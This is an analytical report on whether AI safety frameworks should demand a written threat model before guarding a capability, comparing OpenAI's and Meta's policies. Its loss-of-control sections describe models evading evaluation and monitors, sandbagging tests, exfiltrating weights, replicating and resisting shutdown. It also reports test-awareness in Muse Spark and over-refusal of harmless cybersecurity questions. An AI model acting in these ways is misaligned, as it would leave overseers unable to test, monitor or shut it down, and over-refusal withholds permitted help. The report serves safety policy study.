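# Whether an AI safety framework should require a named threat model before it defends against a capability

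## The question and the terms it uses

An AI safety framework is an AI developer's policy on which dangerous capabilities it will test its models for and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic published the first one in September 2023. Sixteen companies promised to publish their own at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and four more joined later. METR, the research organisation that first proposed such policies, lists twelve in existence by December 2025 in its survey *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

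Developers deliberately keep these frameworks narrow. They most often cover help with biological weapons, cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research. People disagree about how to decide which capabilities to include. Some developers guard against a capability only after somebody has written down how it would lead to severe harm. This report calls that rule the named-threat requirement. The alternative is to guard against a broad kind of ability, or against rising general ability, without such an account. The choice depends largely on harms that nobody has described yet, so evidence alone rarely settles it.

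### How a framework works

A developer first chooses which capabilities to watch. For each one it sets a capability threshold, the level of ability at which the framework calls for stronger safeguards. It then tests its models. If a model crosses the threshold, the developer applies the safeguards and holds the model back if they are not good enough.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) follows this sequence for biology. OpenAI monitors this area because a model that helps with laboratory work could help more people obtain weapons. A model reaches the "High" threshold if it gives a novice with basic technical training meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. Before a release, OpenAI runs automated tests and can add slower studies by human experts. An internal committee then decides whether the model has crossed the threshold.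 If it has, OpenAI does not release it until safeguards (refusals, monitoring of users, limits on who gets access) "sufficiently minimize" the risk. A higher threshold, "Critical", requires safeguards during development.

In OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025, biology is a Tracked Category, a capability that OpenAI measures for every covered model and that has thresholds requiring safeguards. A Research Category is a capability that OpenAI is still studying and that has no thresholds of its own. OpenAI tracked self-improvement in that version but not autonomous replication. In August 2026 OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework, as the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported.

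A threat model describes who or what causes a harm, by which steps, and what the AI system contributes. A threat scenario is one concrete path within that model. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, describes two ways to build a threat model in its *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025). Analysts can start with a catastrophe and ask how AI might enable it, or start with a capability and project how people might misuse it or how it might cause harm by accident. The Forum recommends doing both. Analysts use forecasts, expert surveys, tabletop exercises and studies of comparable technologies.

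### Where the threat model comes in

A framework can require a threat model at two points, the first of which is when a developer chooses which capabilities to track. OpenAI tracks a capability only if it can identify "a causal pathway for a severe harm in the capability area". Severe here means thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A capability with no such pathway gets no threshold, so no test result can trigger the safeguards tied to one.

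OpenAI again requires a threat model when it chooses safeguards. Its staff identify the plausible ways the harm could occur in the planned deployment, match safeguards to each, and decide how to measure whether those safeguards work. A gap at this stage is harder to notice. Even if biology is on the list and the model has crossed the threshold, the only defences against a route nobody wrote down are those OpenAI built for other routes. Some of those will still help. Good security around a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) stops a thief regardless of how the thief planned to use them, but a filter tuned to questions about known pathogens helps much less against a route it wasn't designed for.

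There are good practical reasons to require a named threat model. Without one, it is hard to decide where to set a capability threshold. In a passage that METR reproduces, Google DeepMind identifies the main foreseeable paths to severe harm, then sets its thresholds at the minimal set of capabilities a model would need to follow them. Without those paths, it would need another basis for the thresholds. Assessing marginal risk, the risk a model adds beyond what existing tools already make possible, also requires a threat model, because an assessor needs a described outcome to judge whether a search engine would have helped just as much.

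### Four positions

The positions differ in how much people must know before they start defending against a capability. Suppose a new model can work unsupervised for weeks, and nobody has yet worked out what a disaster involving this ability would look like.

The narrowest position requires a detailed threat scenario, with an actor, tasks, tools and an outcome. Meta starts from a catastrophic outcome and asks whether a model would uniquely enable one of the scenarios leading to it. In one of Meta's scenarios, small cells of low- and moderate-skill actors become able to perform complex wet-lab protocols consistently. Under this position, the model that works for weeks would get no safeguards for that ability until somebody wrote a similarly detailed scenario.

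A looser version requires only a plausible causal pathway within a named domain. OpenAI's wording fits this version, as does the Frontier Model Forum's test of a "credible pathway to extreme harm", which a risk can pass even if the harm is unlikely. It might be enough to point out that the illustrative model could run a cyberattack from start to finish without human help, without specifying the victim or the method. This is still a named-threat requirement, but it is much easier to meet.

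Other people would defend against a capability class, a broad kind of ability that could contribute to many harms, not all of them foreseen. The standard example is acting autonomously for long periods. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a commentary on OpenAI's 2025 version, Zvi Mowshowitz says that defending only against moves one can describe in detail is "doomed", above all for autonomy. OpenAI's first framework had a threat category for unknown unknowns, harms that nobody has yet identified, and he objects to its removal. In his view, the ability to work alone for weeks is reason enough for safeguards.

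The broadest position is a general capability trigger, which is a threshold on a model's overall ability or training compute (the amount of computation used to train it) that isn't tied to a particular harm. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) point out in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* that the EU's AI Act and a 2023 US executive order, since rescinded, both used compute to identify high-risk models. They describe compute as an initial metric for finding models that need more oversight and evaluation, which is a weaker role than determining safeguards. A compute threshold would catch the illustrative model if its training run was large, but it would miss a smaller model with the same skill.

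Widening the list of threats is a different proposal from dropping the need for a list. Raman and colleagues complain that industry frameworks concentrate on catastrophic misuse and neglect harms such as large-scale discrimination and socioeconomic disruption. A developer could add all of these named harms to its list and still refuse to act on anything that nobody had described.

### Two ways to be wrong

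A developer can fail to defend against a real danger, or it can spend effort or withhold benefits over a danger that does not exist. The second mistake matters because the same skill often does both good and harm. For example, the biological knowledge that speeds up drug discovery also makes it easier to build a weapon. Governments face a similar choice, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls the "evidence dilemma". Acting too early can entrench measures that do not work, but waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed.

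The Frontier Model Forum argues that thresholds keep developers from investing in safeguards too early or adding them too late, because stronger safeguards follow when a model reaches a given level. This seems right for a capability that is already listed, but developers can't set a threshold for a harm that nobody has named.

One possible reply is to keep the requirement and get better at naming threats. According to the Forum, some developers study how people use their models after release and consult experts from fields outside the current list. Practice is uneven, however. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which grades company policies, gives a framework built on OpenAI's criteria 0% for identifying unknown risks, because it has no procedure for looking for new risk domains or threat models before deployment. The framework's expert red-teaming (deliberate attempts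 to draw harmful behaviour out of a model) has a different purpose and is required only after a model passes a threshold. A better search would leave fewer dangers undefended without burdening harmless capabilities. It would also take time, and Mowshowitz objects that revising a framework once a threat becomes known is no substitute for preparing beforehand.

Raman and colleagues would accept more of the second mistake to get less of the first. They ask for "good, not perfect" thresholds with a margin of safety, and for erring on the side of safety where data are scarce. Whether that is wise depends on how much harm lies outside the list, which risk analysts were debating long before AI safety frameworks existed.

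### Risk as a list of scenarios

Current AI safety practices often fit badly with established risk management, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026). On missing scenarios the older field has a specific proposal. It comes from Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, two engineers with a background in nuclear safety. They break risk into three questions: what can go wrong, how likely that is, and what the consequences would be. Each answer is a triplet of a scenario s, its probability p and its damage x, and the risk is the whole set:

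R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}, i = 1, 2, …, N

Kaplan and Garrick then take up a criticism of the Reactor Safety Study, the large American assessment of nuclear plants from 1975. Critics argued that the possible scenarios are infinite and any analysis is finite, so they worried less about the accidents in the study than about the ones missing from it. Kaplan and Garrick accept this point about the method but reject the conclusion that nobody should build reactors, because the alternatives have unlisted scenarios too. The same holds for AI, where keeping a model off the market also has consequences that nobody has listed. An incomplete list is therefore not by itself an argument for caution, but it becomes one if the unlisted harms of releasing the model are larger than those of withholding it.

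Their remedy is to add one more row, N + 1, for "other", which contains every scenario not already on the list. They admit that this looks like a logical trick, but it replaces an open-ended worry with the question of what probability to give the extra row. One piece of evidence is always available, which is that no such scenario has happened so far. If one had, it would have its own row. Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability on new evidence, then applies as it would to any other row. If unlisted accidents arrive at a steady rate φ per year, the chance of seeing none in T years is e^(−φT). A long record without such accidents therefore lowers the estimate of φ, while a short one barely changes it.

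Nuclear engineers could pool years of operating experience from many similar plants. AI developers have a shorter record, and each new generation of models makes the earlier years less relevant because the concern is what new models can do that old ones could not. The "other" row needs a figure for damage as well as frequency, and the 1981 paper is much less useful for estimating damage.

Later writers stress completeness. Kaplan (1997), in *The Words of Risk Analysis*, defines risk as the "complete" set of triplets, meaning all the possible scenarios or at least all the important ones. Tosoni, Salo and Zio (2019), in *Scenario comprehensiveness in risk analysis*, consider a list of scenarios comprehensive enough when the remaining uncertainty is too small to change the verdict on whether the system is safe.

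How much falls into the "other" row depends partly on how broad the named rows are. Kaplan and Garrick remark that a scenario such as "pipe break" is a category that includes breaks of many kinds and sizes. Similarly, a row for "AI-enabled cyberattack" would cover many unforeseen attacks that a row for one attack on one type of power grid would not. So a developer who moves from detailed scenarios to pathways, and from pathways to capability classes, moves harms out of "other" and into rows that somebody is defending against.

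### A worked example

Suppose, with numbers invented for illustration, that three named scenarios have expected losses (probability times damage) of 100, 60 and 40, and that all unlisted scenarios together have an expected loss of U. The developer can adopt only one of two safeguards. The specific safeguard cuts the expected loss from the first scenario by 90% and does nothing else. The general one cuts every expected loss by 30%, including U.

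| | Expected loss | Saved by the specific safeguard | Saved by the general safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario 1 | 100 | 90 | 30 |
| Scenario 2 | 60 | 0 | 18 |
| Scenario 3 | 40 | 0 | 12 |
| Unlisted | U | 0 | 0.3U |
| Total | 200 + U | 90 | 60 + 0.3U |

The general safeguard is better when 60 + 0.3U exceeds 90, which means U exceeds 100 and the unlisted harms make up more than a third of the total expected loss. When a strict named-threat requirement governs the choice of safeguards, the developer in effect counts U as zero, compares 90 with 60, and picks the specific safeguard however large U is.

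The result is sensitive to its assumptions, and changing them mostly favours the specific safeguard. A general safeguard may well work worse against threats that its designers didn't have in mind. If it cuts unlisted losses by only 10%, U has to exceed 300 for it to be the better choice. It may also sacrifice more benefits, and an extra loss of 15, in the same units, raises the break-even from 100 to 150. But a general safeguard that cut all losses by more than 45% would be better even if U were zero. A developer who can use both faces an easier decision, because the general safeguard still saves 33 + 0.3U once the specific one is in place.

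Kaplan and Garrick would object to the column of expected losses, because they define risk as probability *and* consequence. Multiplying the two makes a rare disaster look the same as a frequent nuisance. An expected loss of 100 could be a one-in-ten chance of losing 1,000 or a one-in-a-million chance of losing 100 million, and the designers of a framework aimed at catastrophes have reason to treat those differently. The example shows only what follows from leaving U out.

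Nobody has measured U. Defenders of the named-threat requirement can fairly say that a number nobody can check would justify any burden. Their critics can answer that ignoring U treats it as zero, which is unlikely to be right. Tosoni and colleagues' stopping rule suggests a more modest test of whether the plausible range for U straddles the break-even point. If everyone agrees that U is under 100, the named scenarios are enough to decide. Mowshowitz himself allows that listing threats can work for models that do only what humans can anticipate, but he expects most of the danger from more capable models to come from unlisted threats.

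## Meta starts from a catastrophic outcome

Every policy that METR studied in August 2024 used capability thresholds. Six months later, Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* (2025) tied its thresholds to catastrophic outcomes instead and applied the named-threat requirement almost in full. Meta rewrote the framework in April 2026 and relaxed some of its strictest parts.

### From the outcome to the test

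The 2025 framework lists six catastrophic outcomes, three in cybersecurity and three in chemical and biological weapons. Meta includes an outcome only if it meets four criteria:

- **Plausible:** Meta can identify a causal pathway to the outcome and define at least one scenario along it that it can simulate.
- **Catastrophic:** the effects would be large-scale, devastating and potentially irreversible.
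- **Net new:** nobody can currently bring the outcome about at that scale, at that cost or with that kind of actor, using existing tools.
- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** people would feel the effects at once, or nobody could feasibly put them right.

OpenAI borrowed from these criteria for its own framework two months later.

The first criterion is a demanding form of the named-threat requirement, because a harm that is easy to outline can still fail if nobody knows how to simulate it. The fourth criterion excludes damage that builds up slowly and people could partly repair. Meta leaves that kind of damage to its wider governance programme.

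For each outcome, Meta writes threat scenarios describing how particular actors might cause it. It then lists the enabling capabilities, which are the abilities a scenario requires. In the first round of tests, Meta checks only for these. If a model lacks them, Meta continues training it. If it has them, Meta investigates further, sometimes with an uplift study, an experiment comparing people who have the model with people who have only existing resources.

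Finally, Meta asks whether the model would "uniquely enable" the scenario. Its glossary defines this as being an essential controlling factor, meaning the scenario would not occur without that model. Meta says that starting from outcomes helps it avoid "over-ascribing risk" just because a model has a capability. It also wants to focus on the most urgent outcomes rather than spread its effort across theoretical risks that its models may never pose.

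### Following one scenario through

In the first cybersecurity outcome, an AI system automates the whole compromise of a well-defended corporate network, one with up-to-date software and multi-factor logins. In the scenario, an attacker gets into the network, gains higher privileges, moves from machine to machine, finds sensitive data and takes it out. The attacker might want to collect a ransom or steal the company's most valuable intellectual property. The attack must also cost much less than the same service on the black market, or take little time.

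The example of an enabling capability is reliably solving complex capture-the-flag challenges at a professional level. In these exercises, a contestant exploits weaknesses in a system to find a hidden piece of text.

Suppose Meta tests a new model against this scenario. If the model fails the challenges, Meta concludes that the model can't enable the attack and continues training it. If the model does well, Meta tests it on the scenario itself, with the tools that an attacker might add. A model that greatly speeds up several steps but can't complete the attack is "high" risk. Meta limits access to a core research team and does not release the model until mitigations bring the risk down to "moderate".

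If the model can complete the attack, and the attack would not happen without it, the risk is "critical" unless Meta can mitigate it in the planned deployment. When a risk is critical, Meta pauses development and looks for other barriers between the completed scenario and the catastrophe. If it finds one, it writes a new scenario around that barrier, adds it to the framework and reassesses the model, which can lower the risk to "high". If it finds none, development stays paused until Meta has adequate mitigations.

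Searching for further barriers is reasonable in principle, since breaking into one company falls short of a catastrophe. But it also lets Meta move a threshold after a model has crossed it. Meta's own senior staff approve the final assessment, and the 2025 framework gives no fixed numbers for "sufficient performance" or "significant uplift", because Meta considers the science of evaluation too immature for it to set them.

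### The 2026 revision

Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* replaced the 2025 document in April 2026. Its main standard is whether a model could "substantially contribute" to a threat scenario. Meta defines "substantially contribute" as being a material factor in the outcome.

| Level | Test in 2025 | Response in 2025 | Test in 2026 | Response in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | The model would uniquely enable a scenario, and Meta cannot mitigate the risk in the planned deployment | Stop development | Continued development could substantially contribute to a scenario, or deployment could uniquely enable one and Meta cannot mitigate the risk | Develop only if catastrophic risks are within acceptable levels; deploy only with validated mitigations |
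| High | The model gives significant uplift but does not enable any scenario | Do not release | Deployment could substantially contribute to a scenario | Deploy only with mitigations that reduce the risk to moderate or lower |
| Moderate (2026: moderate or lower) | No significant uplift | Release | The model could not substantially contribute to any scenario | Deploy |

The new thresholds are easier to cross, because a model no longer has to be indispensable to an attack before the safeguards apply. This change seems more important than the milder wording of the responses. "Stop" has become "Develop with Mitigations", for example, but the 2025 version also let Meta proceed once it had adequate mitigations.

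Meta also changed how it decides whether an outcome is "net new". It now considers whether people could bring about the outcome with existing tools but without general-purpose AI. Under the older wording, each powerful model released could count as an existing tool, which made the next model look less important. The new wording only partly fixes this, because Meta's definition of an uplift study still gives the control group access to existing AI models. The measured uplift can therefore shrink as those models improve.

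Meta has kept the corporate break-in scenario, but the victim now need only have the security typical of its kind of organisation. Meta has also added a numerical threshold. A model stays at "moderate or lower" if it solves fewer than 75% of simple challenges in every category, given ten attempts at each. If it reaches 75% in any category, Meta provisionally rates it "high" and does not deploy it before running more realistic tests. A complete intrusion into a simulated corporate network without setting off an alert, for example, would confirm the rating.

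Meta used the revised method for two releases in 2026. According to its *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* (April 2026), the Muse Spark model solved 65.4% of the challenges in Cybench, a set of 40 professional-level exercises, on a single attempt. It solved none in a harder test called CyScenarioBench, and Meta rated its cyber risk "moderate or lower". According to the *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (July 2026), the updated model scored 92.9% on Cybench and 0.5% on CyScenarioBench. Meta could no longer rule out a "high" rating before mitigation, so it added refusals and monitoring for offensive cyber requests before releasing the model. This is decent evidence that a scenario-based threshold can lead a developer to act before anyone has suffered the harm, at least when the developer has already listed that harm.

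### Loss of control, with the harms left open

The 2025 framework covered only misuse by people. *Meta's Frontier AI Framework*, a Center for AI Policy critique of that version, called it strange to ignore how AI agents might cause a catastrophe when experts expected agents to be a major trend that year. Version 2 adds loss of control. Meta defines this as humans losing the ability to direct, modify, contain or shut down AI systems that could have significant real-world impact, with no feasible way to regain that ability.

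Here Meta names two control mechanisms whose failure it wants to prevent: the ability to evaluate a model before deployment and the ability to monitor it in operation. It assumes that an uncontrolled system would eventually cause catastrophic harm. It does not try to list the possible catastrophes, because it thinks many of them are not reasonably foreseeable.

In the first of four scenarios, AI development accelerates until new capabilities appear faster than Meta can evaluate them. In the others, a model behaves differently in tests than in use, disables its monitors, or learns to act in ways they don't detect. The first checks are fairly modest, such as whether the model can consistently complete software tasks that would take a professional at least two hours, or whether it can carry out a second, conflicting task alongside its main one without doing noticeably worse at either. If a model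 passes any of these checks, Meta gives it harder tests, such as research tasks representative of a senior engineer's work at the company.

This differs greatly from the cyber and biological scenarios, where Meta specifies a harm to the outside world. Here it specifies only which safeguard would stop working. A safeguard failure is still a named threat, but defending against it comes close to defending against a capability class. Meta reasons that many routes to disaster pass through the same few controls, so protecting those controls also covers routes that nobody has described. One possible reason to apply this reasoning only to loss of control is that outside attackers can choose among many targets and methods, and may never have to get past a control that Meta runs.

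The revision also lists "emerging" outcomes that have no thresholds yet. They include nuclear and radiological harm, AI control of physical machinery such as drone swarms, the erosion of human oversight, and the loss of containment. Loss of containment covers a model that copies its own weights out of Meta's systems or acquires money and computing power for itself. Meta has described these threats and thinks they may be catastrophic, but it keeps them out of the main framework because it considers the available tests too immature. So a model that can work unsupervised for weeks would almost certainly meet the two-hour check and get further testing, but its ability to escape containment would have no threshold of its own.

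### Why a threat model helps

The best case for naming threats first comes from a debate about open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, tried to work out why researchers disagreed so sharply about the dangers. Their answer was that studies were analysing different parts of the problem under different assumptions. Adapting threat modelling from computer security, they set out six steps for assessing marginal risk:

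1. Identify the threat, including who would carry it out, with what resources and by what method.
2. Establish how much of this risk exists without open models.
3. Describe the defences that already exist.
4. Present evidence of the risk that open models add, given the existing risk and defences.
5. Assess how easily people could defend against the added risk.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

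The later steps depend on the first, because a model adds risk only if it supplies something the attacker lacks. In biology, for instance, lack of information may not be the attacker's main obstacle.

Kapoor and colleagues applied the steps to seven published studies, each on a different kind of misuse: spear-phishing, cyberattacks, disinformation, biological weapons, voice-cloning scams, non-consensual intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material. They found the risk analysis incomplete in six. They stress that this doesn't make those studies wrong, but it does mean they don't show by themselves that open models increase the risk to society.

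They also worked through two cases themselves. They judged the marginal risk of open models to be low for automated discovery of software vulnerabilities, because attackers already had similar tools and they expected defenders to keep better access to the best new ones. They reached the opposite conclusion about digitally altered intimate images. People were already adapting open image models to produce sexual images of specific individuals, and the models could run on a phone, which made it generally infeasible to stop them spreading. The method can therefore count against open models as well as for them. One of the paper's 25 authors worked at Meta. The cybersecurity conclusion dates from February 2024 and was conditional on the balance between attack and defence not changing dramatically. A developer would have to repeat the analysis for today's much stronger models.

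Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) argue more generally, in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, that a capability is a source of risk and that its score is an input to a risk model, which should estimate how much harm could occur and how likely it is. A capability score leaves out how attackers behave, which targets they choose and the precise route to harm.

A simple calculation with invented numbers shows why this matters. Suppose 1,000 criminal groups could use a model, 2% of them attempt a major break-in each year, and a successful break-in costs the victim $50 million. If the model raises the success rate from 1% to 5%, the expected annual loss rises from $10 million to $50 million:

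1,000 × 0.02 × 0.05 × $50 million = $50 million

With only ten such groups, the loss after the same improvement would be $0.5 million. The capability score is the same in both cases, but the harm differs by a factor of 100.

This supports starting with scenarios, but it doesn't show that Meta's method is sound. Like Kaplan and Garrick, Touzet and colleagues want estimates of likelihood and severity alongside the scenarios, because scenarios alone can't guide trade-offs. Meta writes the scenarios, then mostly measures whether a model has the skills they require. Touzet and colleagues also looked at nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations, which all combine estimates of probability with firm guarantees against unacceptable events. Their argument doesn't require a developer to wait for a threat model before defending against a capability.

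A scenario also has practical value because it gives outsiders something specific to dispute. One of Meta's illustrative criteria for biology, for example, is that a model should refuse or answer safely at least 80% of the time on a set of dangerous questions, and 40% of the time under a typical range of adversarial attacks. A critic can argue that 40% is too low, but would find it much harder to dispute a promise to be careful about powerful models.

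Scenarios also help Meta target its safeguards. Meta could not rule out that Muse Spark, before mitigation, would substantially contribute to its chemical and biological scenarios, so it added refusals on those subjects, methods to detect persistent misuse, and monitoring of long-term patterns in user behavior. These safeguards should barely affect people asking about most other subjects.

Badly aimed safeguards block legitimate requests. In Meta's tests, Muse Spark alone refused 11% of harmless cybersecurity questions. The default chat mode of Meta's assistant, which adds further defences, refused 30.3%. Those refusals were in a single named domain, and applying similar filters to every subject that might someday prove dangerous could make a model much less useful. General measures such as protecting the weights would not have this effect.

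### When several models can do the same thing

The 2025 version's biggest weakness was the word "uniquely". The Center for AI Policy complained that its meaning was unclear, but the glossary's definition is a problem even when it is clear. Suppose an attack has a 1% chance of success without AI and a 5% chance with any one of three equally good models. Removing one model leaves the chance at 5% because the attacker can use another, so no single model makes a difference, even though the three together made the attack five times as likely to succeed.

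None of these models would uniquely enable the attack, so none would be "critical". Read literally, the 2025 wording might not make them "high" either, because that level covered models that gave significant uplift without enabling any scenario. Meta would presumably have used common sense and rated them "high", but a rule meant to prevent catastrophes shouldn't rely on common sense.

Meta treated each scenario as an essential part of the route to the outcome. If a model did not uniquely enable that part, Meta concluded that the part remained a barrier and the model could not be used to bring about the catastrophe. This doesn't follow, because the part is no longer a barrier if two models can each do it, even though neither uniquely enables it. There could also be a second route that avoids that part.

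Defenders can reply that the test measures what a developer's decision would change. If an equally capable model is already on thousands of hard drives, holding back another one protects nobody and deprives people of its benefits. This argument is good when the other model is open, because nobody can withdraw it. It is weaker when the rival is a closed model that its developer could still restrict, and weaker still if every developer reasons this way about the others. Kapoor and colleagues allow other comparisons, including one between an open release and a more restricted release of the same model. That comparison shows what a developer's choice adds without treating its rivals' behaviour as fixed.

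Meta has largely conceded the point. Each of the three models could be a material factor in the attack and so could "substantially contribute" to it.

### When nobody can recall the weights

If somebody discovers a new danger in a closed model, the developer can restrict or withdraw the model. The developer of an open model can stop distributing it but can't revoke the copies people already have. Kapoor and colleagues list this as a distinctive property of open models, along with the difficulty of monitoring their use. A threat model written after an open model's release therefore comes too late for some of the most useful responses.

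Suppose an undescribed harm causes an expected loss of u per year, and people identify it after d years. If withdrawing the model ends the harm, the total loss from a closed model is u × d. An open model causes losses for T years, until it is obsolete or society has adapted, so the total is u × T. If people recognise the harm after six months and the model stays dangerous for five years, the total loss is ten times as large with an open release. This calculation may understate the loss from a closed model, since users may switch to another system when it is withdrawn. Even so, an open release makes the harms missing from the list considerably more important.

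The best reply is that this justifies stricter testing before an open release, which Meta now requires. When Meta considers releasing a model's weights, it trains the model further in the dangerous domains to estimate the most it could do, and assumes that attackers can retrain it to remove safeguards. Defences outside the model can also help. Social media platforms, for instance, can remove abusive images even though nobody can recall the software that made them. Openness has benefits too, including outside scrutiny that might reveal dangers the developer missed.

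These measures work much better for harms that are already on the list. Extra training in biology shows more of what a model can do in biology, but won't reveal a danger in a field nobody thought to test.

Meta's assessment of Muse Spark depended heavily on how the model was released. *Life After Llama* describes the proprietary release as a pivot away from Meta's open-weight Llama models. Meta assumed that users would not have the weights, so it did not test what would happen if somebody retrained the model for malicious purposes. It also postponed a full assessment of novel biological weapons until a future deployment calls for one. Both choices save effort by following a threat model closely, but they also make the safety assessment depend on nobody stealing the weights.

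### What a good test result can prove

A model may appear safe because the tests were too easy or because the testers failed to draw out its full ability. The model may also recognise that it is being tested. Apollo Research, an outside group that tested Muse Spark, found the highest rate of this recognition it had seen in any model. Meta's follow-up found some effect on behaviour in 3 of 20 evaluations, none of them concerned with dangerous capabilities. Meta acknowledges that a sufficiently sophisticated model could adjust its answers to make the whole evaluation look credible, and that behavioural tests alone cannot rule this out.

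The same caution applies to the six incomplete studies that Kapoor and colleagues examined. These studies don't establish whether open models increase the risk, and someone still has to decide what to do in the meantime. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their six steps can't settle that decision, because the method can't weigh the benefits of a release against its marginal risk and doesn't account for unknown unknowns.

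Meta responds by placing the burden of proof on the claim that a model is safe. Under the revised framework, the first tests are designed to be sensitive, and high scores lead to closer examination. Meta rated Muse Spark "high" for chemical and biological risk because it could not rule out that the model would contribute substantially to a threat scenario, which requires much less evidence than proving that it would. This seems the right way to handle weak evidence, and it answers most of the objection for the domains that Meta tests.

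For everything else, Meta has to find new threats. It holds periodic workshops with experts to identify further outcomes and scenarios, and it admits in a footnote to the revised framework that it can't claim to have anticipated them all. Its staff also studied Muse Spark's personality, its stated values and how its conversations developed without constraints. They had no particular threat in mind and were partly looking for unknown unknowns. Meta treats that work as exploratory and keeps it outside the catastrophic-risk framework. A worrying discovery could lead Meta to add a new scenario, but it would not cross any existing threshold.

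## OpenAI tracked self-improvement but not autonomous replication

Meta keeps its search for unknown unknowns outside its catastrophic-risk framework. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) included such a search, as well as a threshold for autonomous replication, a model's ability to copy itself onto other computers and keep itself running there without human help. OpenAI removed both in April 2025. It kept a threshold for self-improvement, the ability of AI to speed up AI research, although it called the possible consequences "hard-to-predict".

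### The 2023 framework

OpenAI began with four Tracked Risk Categories: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; persuasion; and model autonomy. It meant them to be a minimal set of "tripwires" for any catastrophe it could reasonably envision, and said the list was "almost certainly not exhaustive". It rated models low, medium, high or critical in each category. If a model was still "high" in any category after mitigations, OpenAI would not deploy it. If it was still "critical", OpenAI would not develop it further.

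In model autonomy, a "medium" model could carry out a chain of actions and acquire resources, for instance by setting up a rented server or completing a paid job on the freelancing site Fiverr. A "high" model could do open-ended machine-learning work that took a significant step towards self-improvement. A model could become "critical" in any of three ways:

- It could survive and replicate in the wild at a profit, with minimal human instruction.
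- It could copy itself out of OpenAI's systems despite the security in place.
- It could do AI research with full autonomy, such as finding and confirming a twofold improvement in computing efficiency.

None of these tests mentions a victim or a weapon. OpenAI reasoned that a model able to replicate would be very difficult to control, might adapt to attempts to shut it down, and could probably pursue plans across many domains. So OpenAI was defending against a class of capability, and the ability to replicate was enough to stop development, whatever the model might do afterwards.

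OpenAI (2023) gave its Preparedness team the job of looking for "unknown unknowns", or new categories of risk, partly by following research and monitoring misuse. If the team found one, it would include the evidence for and against adding it to the framework in a monthly report. An internal advisory group would review the case, OpenAI's leadership would decide, and the board could overrule the decision. Aleksander Madry, who led Preparedness, told the US Senate that the team would look for "risks that we might not yet realize we should be tracking".

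Unknown unknowns had no levels or thresholds, so no test result could trigger safeguards under this process. The process made it more likely that somebody would name a danger and get it onto the list, but until that happened, OpenAI would not hold back a model because of it.

### The five criteria

Under its 2025 framework, OpenAI tracks a capability only if it creates a risk that is plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and either instantaneous or irremediable.

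OpenAI's plausibility criterion excludes a worrying capability if nobody can identify a causal pathway from it to a disaster. Meta's 2025 criterion was harder to meet because it also required a scenario that Meta could simulate.

A risk is measurable if OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for the harm. This criterion excludes dangers that are hard to test for, however serious they are. A capability could fail it one year and meet it the next because someone wrote a better test, even if the danger had not changed.

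The severity criterion excludes anything below OpenAI's bar for severe harm. OpenAI leaves smaller harms to its other safety work, even when they are much more likely.

As in Meta's framework, "net new" excludes harms that people could already cause without frontier AI. OpenAI suggests the tools available in 2021 as the baseline. This fixed date avoids the shifting baseline that weakened Meta's 2025 wording.

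OpenAI and Meta share the requirement that harm be instantaneous or irremediable, which excludes damage that builds up slowly enough for society to correct it. OpenAI dropped persuasion in 2025, saying it did not fit the criteria.

OpenAI notes that new kinds of risk may need significant safeguards even if they have not yet harmed anyone. But a capability must meet all five criteria to get a threshold, so one with a clear route to catastrophe gets none if nobody knows how to measure it. Mowshowitz objects that a risk doesn't go away just because it is hard to quantify. He thinks OpenAI should define thresholds anyway, judge qualitatively for now whether models meet them, and treat a model as "High" whenever it might qualify.

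### Comparing the two capabilities

OpenAI divided its old model autonomy category into three. Self-improvement became a Tracked Category, while long-range autonomy (the ability to carry out a long sequence of actions without human direction) and autonomous replication and adaptation became Research Categories. OpenAI said the threat models for these two were "not yet sufficiently mature", though both could become Tracked Categories later.

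Self-improvement has two thresholds. A model is "High" if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024. It is "Critical" if it can fully automate AI research. Signs of this would be a superhuman research agent or, for several months, generational improvements like the step from OpenAI's o1 model to o3 in a fifth of the time they took in 2024.

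The table compares the two capabilities on each criterion. OpenAI has not published such a comparison, so the entries combine its stated reasons with what its definitions seem to imply.

| Criterion | Self-improvement | Autonomous replication |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | Research speeds up until new risks appear faster than OpenAI can identify them | A model spreads to computers that its developer doesn't control and resists shutdown |
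| Measurable | Tests of research skill, and OpenAI's own rate of progress | Tests of separate steps, such as buying computing power |
| Severe | Indirectly, through the failure of oversight | Yes, because OpenAI includes severe harm in its definition |
| Net new | Yes | Yes, since ordinary computer worms copy themselves but can't earn money or make plans |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | Potentially irremediable, according to OpenAI | Potentially irremediable, if nobody can find and delete the copies |

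Replication does at least as well as self-improvement on every criterion except measurability, and better on severity. OpenAI defines replication as a model's ability to survive, copy itself, resist shutdown, acquire resources and commit illegal acts that together cause severe harm, so any model with this ability meets the severity criterion by definition.

A more promising explanation is that self-improvement is easier to measure. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (OpenAI, 2025), which announced the new version, describes Tracked Categories as areas with "mature evaluations and ongoing safeguards". Self-improvement would happen inside the company, where OpenAI can see how fast its research is going. A fully realistic test of replication, which would happen on other people's computers, would require letting a model operate freely on the internet.

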